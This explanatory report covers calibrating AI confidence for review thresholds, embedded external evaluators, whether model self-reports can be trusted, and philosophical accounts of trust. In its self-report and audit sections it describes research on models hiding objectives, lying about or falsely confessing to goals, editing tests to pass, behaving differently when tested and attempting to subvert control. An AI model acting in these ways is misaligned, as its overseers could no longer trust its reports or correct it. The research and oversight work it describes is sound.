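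Kaddour and colleagues suggest using success estimates this way for coding agents, with people reviewing the doubtful patches and the rest accepted without human review. Their results show that this can fail badly if the estimates aren't corrected. Ordinary reviews gave 72% of the failed patches an estimate of at least 70%, so a company that accepted every patch with an estimate that high would have let most of the failures through. Bug-hunting reviews gave 45% of the failed patches an estimate that high.

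### Correcting the number

To recalibrate a model's confidence, a company needs a record of past answers, the confidence stated for each, and whether each was right. *Platt scaling* fits a formula to this record:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × log-odds of stated confidence

Software chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected probabilities fit the past outcomes as well as possible. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that sets *a* to 0 and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. If a model is right 70% of the time when it says 95%, a temperature of about 3.5 corrects the 95% to 70%. The same temperature turns a stated 80% into about 60%.

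Temperature scaling can move confidence towards 50% but never past it. Most of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches failed, so temperature scaling can't correct the model's high estimates for them. Kaddour and colleagues corrected these estimates with Platt scaling, which can also shift every estimate downwards.

*Conformal methods* use past cases to set a rule with a statistical guarantee for future answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a closely related method for choosing when to answer. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the past answers that would have passed and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this bound below a target. If 300 past answers passed and three were wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95%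 upper bound is about 2.6%. That threshold would meet a target of 3% but not one of 2%.

### Sorting help-desk tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applied the review rule to a public collection of 47,837 IT help desk requests, each belonging to one of eight categories. It set the penalty at 0 for a correct automatic decision, 1 for asking a person, and 5 for a wrong automatic decision, which puts the threshold at 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

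A simple word-counting classifier, trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, gave these results on 9,567 others:

| Tickets sorted automatically | Share of all tickets | Accuracy on those tickets | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Confidence of 50% or more | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| Confidence of 60% or more | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
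| None | 0% | – | 1 |

The best cut-off was 60% rather than 80% because the classifier was underconfident. In Gupta's figures, it was right about 85% of the time when its stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, and about 73% of the time when it was between 50% and 60%. A stated 60% therefore meant a true accuracy of roughly 80%. A help desk that applied the 80% threshold to the uncorrected numbers would have needlessly sent many good decisions to a person.

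Language models did much worse. Gupta tested four small or older ones, each with and without examples in the prompt. The most accurate, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, got 47.7% right. GPT-4o mini with examples stated 100% confidence on every ticket and got 45.9% right. Platt and temperature scaling can't directly handle a stated 100% because its log-odds are infinite, so Gupta used *isotonic regression*, which replaces stated confidence with past success rates without reversing the order of any two answers. This changed every 100% to 48%, which is close to the model's actual accuracy but gives the help desk no way to choose between tickets.

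After this correction, seven of the eight set-ups had no tickets with confidence above 80%, so a person would have sorted every ticket. In the eighth, Haiku with examples would have sorted 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly. Having a person sort the tickets was still better than letting Haiku sort them all, which would have cost about 2.6 per ticket instead of 1.

The comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do in general, because the models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of vague categories such as "Miscellaneous". Gupta also chose the costs for illustration and assumed that people always sort tickets correctly. But his result for the classifier doesn't depend on one choice of costs. In 14 of the 16 combinations he tried, a threshold chosen in advance was cheaper than automatically sorting all the tickets or none of them.

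### Auditing patient records

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence in it. Answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the agent and clinician together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

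| Agent's model | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Share sent to a clinician | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | Yes |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet's confidence identified its errors better, so it needed less help from the clinician. Gemini used only five confidence values, and no threshold worked except one that sent every case to the clinician. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% in the test, but the lower bound was about 72.5%, so the result could have been luck.

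A target of 76% is only slightly above what the agents achieved alone, and well below the 90% assumed for clinicians. No clinician reviewed the cases, and the ones where an agent has low confidence may be harder for people too. The results are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether a hospital should use one.

Better confidence estimates can make these thresholds much more effective. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports that dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest estimated confidence raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 4.8 percentage points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on one set of agent tasks, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Dropping only failed attempts would have raised it to 89.4%, so almost every dropped attempt had failed.

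The same work compares its estimates with stated confidence on coding problems. The top tenth of answers ranked by its estimates was right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the top tenth ranked by stated confidence. If a wrong answer costs $500 and a review costs $50, skipping review saves an average of $40 per answer at 98% accuracy and nothing at 90%.

A developer can also train a model to abstain instead of setting a threshold afterwards. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them. A separate threshold is also easier to change when the consequences of an error change.

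### When the tasks or the model change

Suppose a company finds that when its coding agent marks a small bug fix at 95% confidence, the patch works 92% of the time. The company lets these patches skip review, at an expected loss of $40 each. It then gives the agent database changes, where patches marked at 95% work only 60% of the time, and the expected loss rises to $200 each. Correcting 95% to 92% is now wrong. Conformal guarantees fail too, because they assume that new cases come from the same mix as past ones.

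An upgrade to a better model can make an old correction wrong in the other direction, so that people check good patches.

Even switching hosting companies can change a model's accuracy. When Gupta ran a version of the same Llama model through a different host, with the same prompt and examples, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 40.9%, partly because the model less often ran out of space before answering. Meyer and colleagues warn that updates to commercial models may also change their calibration, and their own results changed with how they worded the request for confidence. A correction to stated confidence therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt and type of task.

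Chatrath and colleagues recommend keeping the results for each case along with the exact versions of everything that produced them. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate the threshold from these records. If the agent, its tools or the type of case changes, the company must rerun the test.

### How many cases to check

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, we find the value of *e* that makes this chance 5%. For small error rates, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A company that wants to claim an error rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 cases without a mistake. If it finds some mistakes, it needs more:

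| Errors found | Cases needed to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Only answers that would skip review count towards the total. Haiku sorted 19 tickets without a mistake, but Gupta calculates that its true accuracy on such tickets could be as low as 82.4%, just above the 80% it needed.

Many decisions don't require an error rate below 1%. If a wrong answer loses the company $500 and a check costs $50, the company needs to know only that fewer than 10% of the answers are wrong, and 29 cases without an error are enough. But a model with a 3% error rate, whose answers clearly don't need review, would fail this test 59% of the time by making at least one error. With 100 cases, the company can allow up to four errors, and the same model would pass about 82% of the time. A company that already reviews all of the model's work can collect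 this evidence at little extra cost by recording the stated confidence and the result of each review.

### Audits and logs

Once the company accepts some answers without review, it stops learning how often they are wrong. It can find out by auditing a random sample. If it accepts 10,000 patches a month without review, checking them all would cost $500,000, while checking 300 would cost $15,000. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 5%, the audit would find about 15 errors instead of three. The company should choose the sample from real jobs after they finish, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

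Random audits often miss rare, severe errors. An error that happens once in 10,000 answers and costs $1 million adds $100 to the expected cost of each answer, twice the price of a check, but a random audit of 300 answers would miss it 97% of the time. A person should therefore review any job that could do such damage, such as deleting customer records, whatever confidence the agent states. The framework by Chatrath and colleagues allows for a separate limit on severe failures.

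Software can compare every work report, not just a sample, with the agent's log, as Yang and colleagues' detector does. Suppose this check costs $1, finds half of the faulty patches and never rejects a good one. It then pays for itself if more than 0.4% of patches are faulty. It can also reduce human review. A patch with an 85% chance of working falls below the 90% threshold and needs review, but if it passes the log check, its chance of working rises to about 92% and it can skip review. The check only catches faults that leave a trace in the log, which can show that an agent ran the tests but not that the tests were good enough.

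### Outside evaluators

Users can audit the work a model does for them, but they can't inspect its training or the versions a developer uses internally. Outside evaluators can sometimes inspect these for them. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model come too late. The Hugging Face incident, for instance, arose much earlier in development.

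In September 2026, Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and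 would publish its results.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. The team's access is limited to what the project covers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the company's monitoring.
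- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that it will also publish findings.

Transluce's review may matter most for self-reports, because a developer's published rate of false claims is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so a company that uses the model still has to check the model's stated confidence on the company's own tasks.

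Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only the access each assessment is thought to need. Under Apollo's publication terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without all the evidence for it, but Apollo can tell them what is missing and how much it matters.

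In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One transcript showing an attempt would disprove this, but evaluators can't prove it by finding no attempts in a sample. If they can recognise every attempt and find none in 300 random transcripts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million sessions.

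### Decisions without a known right answer

All of these checks depend on someone being able to tell whether the model was right. Benk and Sokol object that this isn't possible for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly says the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the AI, but that doesn't settle whether taking the path was a good decision.

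Benk and Sokol argue that matching trust to reliability makes sense for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, goals and possible outcomes. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown, and the AI's advice may change what the person wants. They want AI systems to help people work out their goals and options, as well as recommend a choice.

One reply is that trust calibration only needs a better mathematical basis. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) use a framework that compares people's reliance on an AI with that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows the value of every outcome and updates beliefs correctly. Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2025) find that studies of AI-assisted decisions often underspecify the decision problem, and suggest treating studies without such a framework as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach works only after someone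 has settled the options and goals, so it leaves out the cases that interest them most.

The review threshold has the same limitation, although it doesn't require precise values. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right and a check costs $50, the programmer only has to decide whether an error would cost more than $1,000. She can probably judge that for a patch. Judging the cost of an error is much harder if she asks the agent whether her company should rewrite its payment system. She can still check the facts behind the advice, such as how many payments failed last year, but she can't infer from the agent's record on such facts whether the rewrite is worth doing.

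## When can developers believe what a model says about itself?

A model's claims about its tendencies, goals and inner states can give developers useful leads. Developers can treat such a claim as evidence only if they have tested similar claims by the same model and found them reliable, and if the model has little incentive to mislead them. Models have some knowledge of themselves, but they often deny things that are true of them and sometimes make false confessions.

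### Why these claims are hard to check

Developers need to run a model many times to check a claim such as "I rarely skip files". Even thousands of runs might not show whether "I have no hidden goal" is true, because a model with such a goal could behave well until it had a good opportunity to pursue it. A claim such as "this task is frustrating" has no agreed test, because researchers don't know what inside a model would make it true.

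A model can also make a true claim about itself without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models). The description is correct, but the model may have learned it in training, as it learns other facts. Its accuracy is therefore no reason to believe the model's claim that, for instance, it has no hidden goal.

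### Accuracy and grounding

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) set two tests for a self-report. The first is *faithfulness*, meaning that the report accurately describes what the model does. The second is *grounding*, meaning that the process described helps cause the report. They call a report "introspection" only if it passes both tests.

Suppose a coding agent says it always runs the tests before finishing a job, and its logs confirm this. If the agent learned the claim from its developer's documentation, the report is accurate but not grounded. If the developer retrained the agent and it stopped running the tests, a grounded report would change too, but a memorised one would stay the same and become false.

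A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model later called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test and also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its internal state, but the model hadn't chosen the word in either case.

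Lindsey adds the requirement that the report not depend on the model reading its own output. A model that has written three paragraphs about the sea can infer from them that it is preoccupied with the sea, but so can any other reader. Such a report may save a developer some reading, but it gives no information beyond what is already in the transcript.

### Models that can and can't describe their own choices

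Atkinson and colleagues created models whose self-reports they could check. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing a hotel for Prometheus based on distance to the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age of the building. They gave each character random preferences, so Prometheus might like noisy hotels. A model that relied on common sense would therefore often describe his preferences wrongly.

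The training data contained only examples of choices, not the preferences behind them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each of the five features. They estimated the real weights from its choices and calculated how closely its answers correlated with them.

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of self-reports with choices |
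|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them, and it learned to describe them without any training on self-reports. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but didn't learn to describe the preferences, and two of them ended up with self-reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

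The researchers then asked whether they could recognise accurate self-reporters without reading the reports. They trained the early and late versions of the model on new characters, one at a time, and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version described its choices accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the self-reports. They then compared the two patterns using a measure on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

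The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64 in the accurate models, while in the inaccurate models contributions to the choices peaked 11 layers later than those to the self-reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce the description to use it. In a further experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, restricting training to roughly the first quarter to half of the layers made its self-reports more accurate, which supports this explanation.

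The measure is much better at telling the two groups apart than at showing whether an individual model is accurate. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers report, about one in six accurate models would score below the average for inaccurate models. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence of accuracy and a low score as weak evidence against it. But every accurate model in this comparison was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the scores may partly reflect the amount of earlier training.

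The method could be valuable for claims that nobody can check against behaviour, but so far the researchers have validated it only for five numerical preferences that they themselves had put into the models.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey tested whether models can notice a change to their internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about a word, then subtracted the average for other words to find the pattern for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded if it identified the concept and reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word.

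At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more agreeable.

In some failures, the model's report clearly didn't match its state. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also did much worse when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, and only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

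*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar tests on Gemma 3 27B before and after its training as an assistant. Before this training, the model claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. Afterwards, it made no false claims but missed most injections. The researchers suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%.

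The table shows how much a developer could learn from each version's answers if half of all trials included an injection.

| Version of Gemma | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one | Chance of an injection after a yes | Chance of an injection after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | about 40% | 42.3% | about 50% | about 50% |
| After assistant training | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
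| With the refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

When the ordinary assistant reports an injection, that is excellent evidence that one occurred, but a denial barely lowers the chance, from 50% to 47%. Removing the refusal pattern makes denials more informative and positive reports slightly less so. The ordinary assistant therefore had information about its state that it usually failed to report.

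Such tests show that self-reports can depend on internal states, but nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use. Lindsey also warns that even when a model correctly identifies an injected concept, the rest of its answer may be invented. When Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as intense or unnatural, the experiment could confirm only that the model had noticed the thought and named it correctly.

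### Predicting their own behaviour

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested self-knowledge by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. If both were trained on the same record of that behaviour but the first predicts it better, the first probably has information about itself that the other lacks. Binder and colleagues found this advantage in models trained to predict their own behaviour.

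Later results are less consistent. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models nine types of questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, which they checked by running the model on both versions. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence in a mathematics problem wouldn't change their answers. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

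High accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If only 5% of changes affect a model's answer, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no effect. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. Current models did somewhat better than the rule but made some large errors. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did.

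Reinforcement learning made three families of open models better at predicting their own behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to new types of questions. But models didn't consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did, although in another pair, models had some advantage in predicting themselves. The improvement may therefore come largely from learning how language models tend to behave.

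A developer who only needs accurate predictions of a model's behaviour may not care where they come from. But if another model can predict that behaviour equally well, the developer can use that model's predictions instead of relying on the first model's honesty.

### False confessions

Some language models agree with false accusations about themselves, so developers can't trust their confessions on the grounds that an innocent person has little reason to confess. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were harmless, such as whether it was trained to help users, and others were accusations. The model agreed with four false accusations, including that it had a hidden objective and that it had a goal it wasn't meant to disclose, but it denied having a *secret* objective.

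The researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. It denied having this objective on eight of the 11 relevant questions and falsely confessed to a secret objective to take over the world. The original Llama had no hidden objective but answered yes to four of the 11 questions, one more than the version that had one, so a developer who counted confessions would have suspected the wrong model.

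We can't tell from these answers whether the altered model was lying or didn't know about its objective. Cooney and colleagues stress that it may not have known. In that case, making the model more honest wouldn't produce a true confession.

Newer models falsely confess to misbehaviour much less often than older ones. When asked about four types of misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each. Two recent Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. But a model that denies every accusation also has a low rate of false confessions. To learn whether a model's denials depend on how it actually behaves, a developer has to ask the same questions of models that do misbehave in these ways.

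### Trained denials

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, argues that companies train models to deny having preferences or experiences, and that this makes the models' other self-reports less trustworthy. DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, wrote a response, and then answered questions about what writing it had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of their first answers and denied having experiences in 18% of their last answers.

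Denial rates for individual models often changed greatly during the conversation. GPT-5.1 gave a denial in 5% of its first answers and 85% of its last ones. DeTure treats such changes as signs of trained misrepresentation, but the first and last questions were different. A model could choose a prompt and then deny having experienced anything without contradicting itself. A chess program also prefers some moves to others, and few people would conclude that it enjoys them.

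DeTure also didn't compare models before and after the training that supposedly causes the denials, and another language model labelled the answers. The experiments on Gemma are better evidence that training can suppress true reports, because the researchers knew whether they had injected a concept. But the same assistant training also eliminated Gemma's false claims, so a company that stopped teaching its models to deny having inner states might get more false reports along with the true ones.

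DeTure also worries that a model trained to misreport one thing will misreport others. This is possible, since other researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. But DeTure didn't test whether models that deny having preferences give less accurate accounts of other things, such as their work.

### Reports that change with the wording

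A self-report that describes a model's situation should stay much the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their distress from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

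The models could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, its distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the full set of experiments succeeded. A tool that reported the system's status had a smaller effect. The soothing description lowered the ratings even when Szeider replaced the message with a neutral one.

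Part of the drop might have happened without the tool. Models were instructed in its description to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall. But ratings were also lower over whole sessions with this tool than with the status tool, which is harder to explain this way.

The models' ratings may even have been honest. People sometimes do feel better after taking a placebo, so their reports of feeling better can be true. Szeider allows that a model's internal state might similarly change with the wording. Whether or not the ratings were honest, a developer couldn't use them to find out whether the task was going well.

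### Can training make self-reports honest?

Developers can train models to admit when they have lied or misbehaved. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to answer honestly when asked about its earlier deception. Its average honesty rate on five unfamiliar tests rose from 27% to 52%. Three of those tests used models that had been trained to lie about a subject the honesty training didn't cover. The improvement therefore extended beyond the lies in the training examples, though the models still failed to answer honestly nearly half the time.

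Training a model to answer follow-up questions honestly seems to work only where the model would otherwise have lied. Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to lie in half of its first answers and to tell the truth whenever a follow-up question asked about them. When they trained only the truthful follow-ups, without the lies, the training had almost no effect on later tests, because the model had already answered such follow-ups honestly every time.

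Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate, marked section of its output in which it would always be honest, even if it lied elsewhere, but it often repeated the same lies there. Training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to use the marked section worked at least as well. OpenAI's confession training, which rewards a model for accurately reporting its own misbehaviour, modestly improved the reports. It may have made them more thorough rather than more honest, since OpenAI found no deliberate omissions even before the training.

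To train a model to be honest about hidden goals, developers need situations in which the model lies about itself and they know the truth. They can create such situations by giving a model a secret, as in these experiments, but they can't do this for a goal they don't know the model has. They have to hope that honesty about planted secrets carries over to real ones. A model could also learn to confess only to the kinds of things its graders already know about, which would look the same as general honesty in training.

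Honesty training can't supply self-knowledge that a model lacks, either. The training by Zeng and colleagues addresses that problem more directly, because it rewards a model for predicting its behaviour correctly, whether or not its earlier errors were lies. (Some developers have also made promises to models in return for honest answers, which a later section discusses.)

### Leads and evidence

A self-report is useful as a lead if investigating it takes little effort compared with the value of what the developer might find. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using self-reports to suggest explanations and to decide quickly what deserves a closer look. If a coding agent reports that it sometimes edits tests to make them pass, the developer can search its logs for edited tests. The search takes an hour or so and could prevent months of faulty work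 if the report is true.

A confession is stronger evidence of a problem when models without the problem rarely confess to it. Suppose 5% of models have a certain hidden tendency, and these models admit it 60% of the time. If the other models falsely confess 20% of the time, as Llama did on some questions, a confession raises the chance of the tendency from 5% to only 14%. If they falsely confess 2.5% of the time, the highest rate for the Qwen models, it raises the chance to 56%. Either result would justify an investigation, but not telling customers that the model has the tendency.

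Before using self-reports as evidence, the developer has to establish how accurate that kind of report has been. Barez and colleagues recommend several checks. The most informative is to change the supposed cause. If the agent says it chose a database because of a comment in the code, the developer can delete the comment and run the job again. If the agent makes the same choice, the comment probably wasn't necessary. The developer can also rephrase the question to see whether the explanation changes, and compare the explanation with other evidence about the model's internals.

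If the developer tests 300 randomly selected explanations in this way and 270 hold up, it can be about 90% confident in an untested explanation from the same agent on the same kind of job. Self-reports are most useful as evidence when used like this, because the developer doesn't have to test every one. As with stated confidence in answers, the record stops applying if the developer changes the model or the type of job. It is also weak evidence about the model's reliability on questions where it has more reason to mislead, such as whether it should be shut down.

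Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't establish the *absence* of deception or hidden objectives. In the example above, a denial would lower the chance of the hidden tendency from 5% to between 2% and 3%. Even that reduction assumes that a model with the tendency admits it 60% of the time. A model that has learned to hide the tendency might never admit it, and its denial would then provide almost no evidence that the tendency is absent. The developer therefore has to look for evidence in the model's behaviour, logs and internal workings.

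For now, developers can treat a model's reports of feelings or other inner states as leads at most. A rising distress rating might prompt a developer to check the log, which would show whether the agent is stuck on an impossible task. But the developer has no similar way to check whether the agent was distressed, and so can't establish how often such reports are true.

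## Does being trusted change how a person behaves?

Being trusted sometimes changes how people behave, and when it does, their past behaviour is not a good guide to how far to trust them. In laboratory games, players more often repay a partner who chose to trust them than a partner who had no choice, and some do less for a partner who restricts them. The size of these effects varies a lot between experiments. Philosophers disagree about what causes the effects, and about whether trusting someone in order to improve them is really trust.

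### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes trust as dependence on goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, relying on someone to act out of fear isn't trusting them. If a shopkeeper leaves an employee alone with the till because a camera would record any theft, she may be certain the money is safe, but she isn't trusting him in Baier's sense. His goodwill can grow or shrink depending on how she treats him.

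In *The Ethics of Trust* (1960), H. J. N. Horsburgh described *therapeutic trust*, which aims to make the trusted person more trustworthy. Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) gives the example of a shopkeeper who discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to let him run the till. She may decide to do so without believing that he is honest.

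The employer might hope that her trust will keep the employee from taking the money this week, or that it will gradually make him a more honest person. Both would be examples of *trust-responsiveness*, the tendency to become more reliable because someone trusts you. Horsburgh's idea is appealing mostly because of the possibility of lasting change, but experiments usually measure a single decision.

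### Why trust might make people more reliable

Philip Pettit, in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), explains trust-responsiveness by people's desire for the good opinion of others. His argument has three main premises:

- Most people want others to think well of them.
- By openly relying on someone who could let her down, a truster shows that she thinks well of that person.
- The person would lose her good opinion by letting her down.

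The shopkeeper's trust therefore gives the employee a new reason to be honest. She can reasonably trust him without evidence of his honesty, as long as she has evidence that he cares what people think of him. If customers see her leave him in charge of the till, he also risks losing their good opinion. Pettit calls this cunning because a rather self-interested wish to be well thought of leads the employee to act as an honest person would.

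Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, defines trust partly by its expected effect on the trusted person. On this account, a truster lets the other person see that she is relying on them, and expects this to give them more reason to prove reliable. She may expect this because she thinks they are trustworthy, because she thinks they want her esteem, or both. Pettit argues that neither reason is good enough when people know each other only through the internet.

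The desire for esteem has two limits as a source of honesty. If the employee finds out that the shopkeeper considers him a thief who enjoys praise, he has no good opinion to lose, and he might even enjoy outwitting her. He can also keep both the money and her esteem if he can take £20 without anyone noticing. Alfano allows for this in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* when he writes that trust can lead people to become trustworthy "or at least simulate" it.

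Victoria McGeer puts hope at the centre instead. McGeer (2008), in *Trust, hope and empowerment*, argues roughly as follows:

- It can be reasonable to hope that someone will do well, even when the evidence is too weak to predict that they will.
- Someone who acts on this hope shows the other person what they could be.
- People can adopt that picture of themselves and find the energy to live up to it.

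The employee then stays honest because he has begun to see himself as someone who can run a till, and he may stay honest when nobody is watching. The shopkeeper can be open about her doubts and tell him that she isn't sure how this will go but thinks he can do it. However, her hope won't help if he doesn't share it or can't do what she hopes for.

In *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017), McGeer and Pettit together argue that trust can improve a person's *ability* to do the right thing, as well as their motivation. Their argument also has three steps:

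- When a truster makes it clear that she is relying on someone, her reliance gives that person a reason to come through.
- People's capacity to respond to reasons isn't fixed, and it depends partly on how others treat them.
- Treating someone as able to respond to a reason strengthens this capacity.

A runner who can't get out of bed at six may manage it easily when a friend is waiting on the corner. The friend gives her another reason to get up and also makes it easier to act on the reasons she already had, such as her health. Similarly, the employee may always have wanted to be honest but been bad at resisting temptation.

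These explanations lead to different predictions. If the employee wants only esteem, the shopkeeper's trust should not influence him when she can't find out what he did. If he is responding to her hope, her trust may influence him even then, and should still do so if she admits some doubt. If her trust makes him better able to respond to reasons, it should help him most when he already wants to be honest but finds it difficult. Economic experiments have mostly tested whether trust changes behaviour at all, which all three explanations predict.

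### Can you trust someone you doubt?

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, objects that people who trust for therapeutic reasons don't fully trust. The argument runs like this:

1. To trust someone fully to do something, you must believe that they will do it.
2. You can believe something only for reasons that you think bear on whether it is true.
3. The good that trust would do doesn't bear on whether the person will do what you trust them to do.
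4. So you can't fully trust someone because of the good it would do.

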